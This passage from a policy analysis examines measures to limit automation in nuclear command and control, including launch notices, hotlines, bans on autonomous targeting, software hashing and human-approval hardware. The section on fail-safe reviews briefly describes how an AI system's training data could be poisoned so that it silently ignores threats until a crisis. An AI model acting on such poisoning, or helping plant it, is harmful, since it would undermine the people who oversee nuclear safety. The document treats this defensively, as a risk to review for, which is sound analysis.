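| Shared definitions | Almost nothing about equipment | Whether later statements use the agreed terms |
| Answers to the five questions | When a system is on, who can stop it and what happens if contact fails | A little, from exercises and alerts |
| Launch notification | When and from where a test missile will fly, and where it should land | Almost everything, within minutes of launch |
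| Incident hotline | That a fault has happened, and perhaps where | Details such as the position of a lost vehicle |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on NC3 | Which sites count as NC3, if the parties list them | Attacks, but not always whether a machine chose the target |
| Internal fail-safe review | That a review took place | Almost nothing |
| Physical separation of launch systems | Where warheads are stored, or which links do not exist | Storage sites and traffic; cables only by inspection |

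#### Definitions and answers

Shared definitions would meet Russia's stated objection, and the five powers already have a forum in which to write them. They might make faster progress by leaving out the term "AI" and listing the steps of a nuclear operation: detecting a launch, assessing it, recommending a response, choosing targets, passing on the order and firing. Each government could then state whether a machine may complete each step without a person. This approach would cover a rule-based dead hand as well as a language model, and diplomats would not need to renegotiate the definitions for each new kind of software. It would not settle how much an officer must understand before an approval counts as control. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also complained that the resolution did not consider what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons.

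Answering a rival's five questions would reveal more. A state could name the general kind of trigger, such as a nuclear explosion on its territory, without describing its sensors. It could say that a system stays off in peacetime, or that people in more than one place have the power to stop it. It should not say what could fool the system.

The most delicate question is what a state would do if communications failed. If it promised never to launch after losing contact with its leaders, an attacker would learn that cutting communications might paralyse the state's forces. If it said that authority would pass to surviving officers, it would deter such an attack and warn the rival that striking a command post could mean losing control of the war. Britain has come close to this second kind of declaration with its letters of last resort, whose existence is public but whose contents are secret.

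#### Notification and hotlines

Launch notification has the longest record. According to *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), Russia has agreements with the United States and China to give notice of certain missile launches. Britain and France give notice voluntarily under an international code of conduct, according to the same analysis. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington and others before its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. ECFR considers an agreement between the United States, Russia and China one of the more feasible next steps after Shenzhen.

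A launch notice reveals little that warning satellites would not detect a minute after launch. It helps people interpret their machines' output, and it can prevent the software from raising an alarm if somebody enters it in time. Norway's 1995 notice did neither, probably because it never reached the Russian radar crews. An agreement therefore needs to name a duty office that is staffed at all hours and required to pass notices on to the operators. States could also extend notification to exercises that rehearse nuclear release, such as Able Archer, and to tests of rockets that transmit launch orders, such as the 1984 test that the United States failed to understand.

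The United States and Russia each run a nuclear risk reduction centre. ECFR reports that the two countries used the link between them on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the alert of American forces after the terrorist attacks was not aimed at Russia. China has no equivalent centre. ECFR thinks Britain and France could also set up their own.

A hotline is less useful if the message is only a denial. Suppose the United States detects a Russian underwater vehicle and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is attacking. If Moscow would claim an accident 95 per cent of the time after a real accident and 50 per cent of the time during an attack, the claim lowers the estimated chance of an attack only to about 34 per cent. Suppose Moscow also gives the vehicle's position and depth and invites the Americans to destroy it. It might do this 80 per cent of the time after a real accident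 and 2 per cent of the time during an attack. The estimate then falls to about 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why states should agree beforehand on which facts they would hand over after a malfunction.

#### A ban on autonomous attacks against NC3

States could also agree never to let a machine select the radars, satellites or command posts of a rival's nuclear forces as targets. Few governments would want a machine to make that choice, so the ban should be easy to accept. Arms Control Today writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, so the danger is not purely theoretical. The article does not establish that a machine selected the targets.

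Programming a weapon to avoid nuclear warning and command sites requires a list of them, which would also help an enemy who wanted to attack them. The parties could start by listing the large warning radars, which satellites have photographed for decades, and leave out mobile and buried command posts. But the omitted sites are the ones an attacker is most likely to hit by mistake. If a command post also runs conventional forces, its owner could use a ban on attacking it to protect troops in a conventional war.

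Even if both sides kept to the ban, people could still order the same attack. A government whose radar has just been destroyed will care more about the loss than about who or what chose the target. A ban on all attacks against NC3 would be more useful, but states with counterforce plans would have to give up part of them.

The general talks on autonomous weapons give little reason for optimism. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November ended with a promise of further discussions over the next two years. Around 100 countries had backed regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. A short ban that covers only nuclear command might avoid some of that opposition, because it would not stop anybody from using autonomous weapons on a battlefield.

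#### Reviews and separation

In a fail-safe review, a government looks for ways in which its own weapons could launch by mistake, through a malfunction, a hacker or a false warning. The US Congress ordered one for American nuclear forces in December 2021. A government can carry out a review without negotiating or disclosing anything, and the review would reduce the danger to a rival even if the rival never heard of it. A review would also be a good time to look for tampering. A 2023 study by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examined how opponents might interfere with AI in NC3. Citing that study, Mennesson and Harjani warn that someone could corrupt a program's training data so that it ignored particular threats, and that this might stay hidden until a crisis. States could exchange the methods of their reviews and keep the findings secret.

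Physical separation can mean storing warheads away from missiles, or leaving no electronic connection between the computers that detect an attack and the equipment that fires. Separate storage is partly visible from space and slow to reverse, so it does well on the R − D test. But it also makes the warheads easier to destroy in one attack and rules out launch on warning, so a state that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike is unlikely to accept it. A missing connection is less of a burden on the owner, because an officer can carry the message across the gap in seconds, but a rival could confirm it only by looking inside the building.

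Arms Control Today proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop software from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. These would be useful as an engineering safeguard. But a firebreak written in software, like detargeting, would be quick to undo and hard for a rival to verify. Requiring somebody to plug in a cable or unlock a cabinet would make the firebreak a little slower to remove and give inspectors something to see.

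### Does disclosure help the attacker?

Officials have a serious argument for keeping all of this secret, because an attacker could use the same facts. Disclosure is also riskier for states with smaller arsenals. In a 2025 debate about nuclear transparency in general, China told the disarmament committee that any measures should take account of differences in the size of countries' nuclear forces. China is expanding its arsenal, so this is partly a convenient excuse, but the argument has some merit. If a leak lets an attacker destroy ten more launchers, a state with 400 can still retaliate, while a state with 30 might not be able to.

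A rival needs different information to avoid an accident than to carry out an attack. To keep its exercises from looking like a first strike, it must know roughly what the other side treats as a sign of attack. To defeat the warning system, it needs the sensors' frequencies, thresholds and blind spots. It can know that the loss of a command post would pass authority to someone else without knowing where the post is. Governments already publish the duties of leaders and the conditions for nuclear use in their doctrines, so they evidently think the benefit of publishing outweighs the risk.

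A state that disclosed which signs it treats as evidence of an attack would also show an attacker what to avoid before a surprise attack. It could reduce this risk by saying only what it will not count as an attack, such as a single missile test announced in advance, and keeping the rest of its list secret. An attacker could then disguise a strike as a test, so the state would have to limit the promise, for instance to one missile on an announced path. General statements about procedure and notice of launches are probably all that a state with a small, vulnerable force can safely offer.

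### Does ambiguity deter?

Some governments want rivals to be unsure when they would use nuclear weapons. Russia states this aim openly in its doctrine. An opponent who does not know where the threshold lies may stay well away from it.

Much of this benefit comes from uncertainty about what a leader will decide, and a state can keep that uncertainty while explaining how its automated systems work. If Russia stated that no automated system would fire without an order from a living person, other states still could not predict what that person would do. Uncertainty about a machine's trigger can also deter an opponent who suspects that the trigger exists, but it can lead even a cautious opponent to set the machine off by mistake.

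Ambiguity about automation helps a state if it discourages more deliberate challenges than it causes accidental ones, but nobody has data on either. A state that relies on the fear of a dead hand may judge that ambiguity benefits it. A state without one gains little by letting rivals suspect that it has one, because they may respond with preparations of their own. Britain, France and the United States seem to have reached this conclusion, since they have disclaimed machine control while staying vague about when they would use nuclear weapons.

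### Can anyone check a promise about software?

An inspector checking that a launch system needs human approval would have to know what the code does, that the missiles depend on it and that nobody has replaced it. Cryptography could help with the last of these. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different string. If a state gave its rival the hash of its launch software, the rival could not work out the code from it. On a later visit, inspectors could watch a trusted device recalculate the hash and learn whether the program had changed.

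The inspectors would still not know what the program did, unless the owner had let them examine it once. The owner could also run a second, undeclared program on another machine, or update the first one as soon as the visitors left. Seals on the hardware and repeated visits would make this harder, but would require letting foreign inspectors into a state's most secret rooms. Even visits to nuclear test sites are contentious. CNN reported in October 2026 that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits with China and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that they had made no such proposal.

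Governments have not made much progress on verification tools either. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a group of scientific experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament. Russia said it would vote against the proposal and would not treat the group's work as authoritative, arguing that verification should follow from a particular agreement. The United States voted against it because of the cost. Those objections concerned warheads and missiles, which are easier to count than computer programs. The New START treaty, which had limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

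Hardware would be easier to check than software. If two officers must turn keys to physically complete a circuit, an inspector can understand the arrangement without reading any code. A state could demonstrate this at one launch site, as a model, without opening its command centre. The demonstration would not rule out a hidden second circuit, but a secret bypass at every site would require engineers, contractors and maintenance crews, any of whom might reveal it, so a rival could be more confident that none existed.

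Perry World House adds that rapid progress in AI is a weaker objection to agreements than people think. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will still be changing for years. Because AI comes largely from private companies, some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and negotiators could refer to them without revealing secrets. This argument works better for software in conventional forces and intelligence than for nuclear command, where governments secretly commission equipment to their own specifications.

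A promise that nobody can check may still change behaviour inside the state that makes it. Officials writing a policy on human control must decide who approves what. Engineers receive a requirement, and an officer who sees it broken has grounds to object. A government that later deployed an automatic launch system would also be shown to have broken its promise if the system came to light.

Such promises have a mixed record, however. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Most states have less reason to cheat on a promise not to build a machine that launches missiles, because a secret one adds nothing to deterrence, whereas a secret germ weapon would have given the Soviet Union a military advantage. But a state that expects its leaders to die in the first hour of a war might sign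 the promise and still want the machine for its own reassurance, as Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter.
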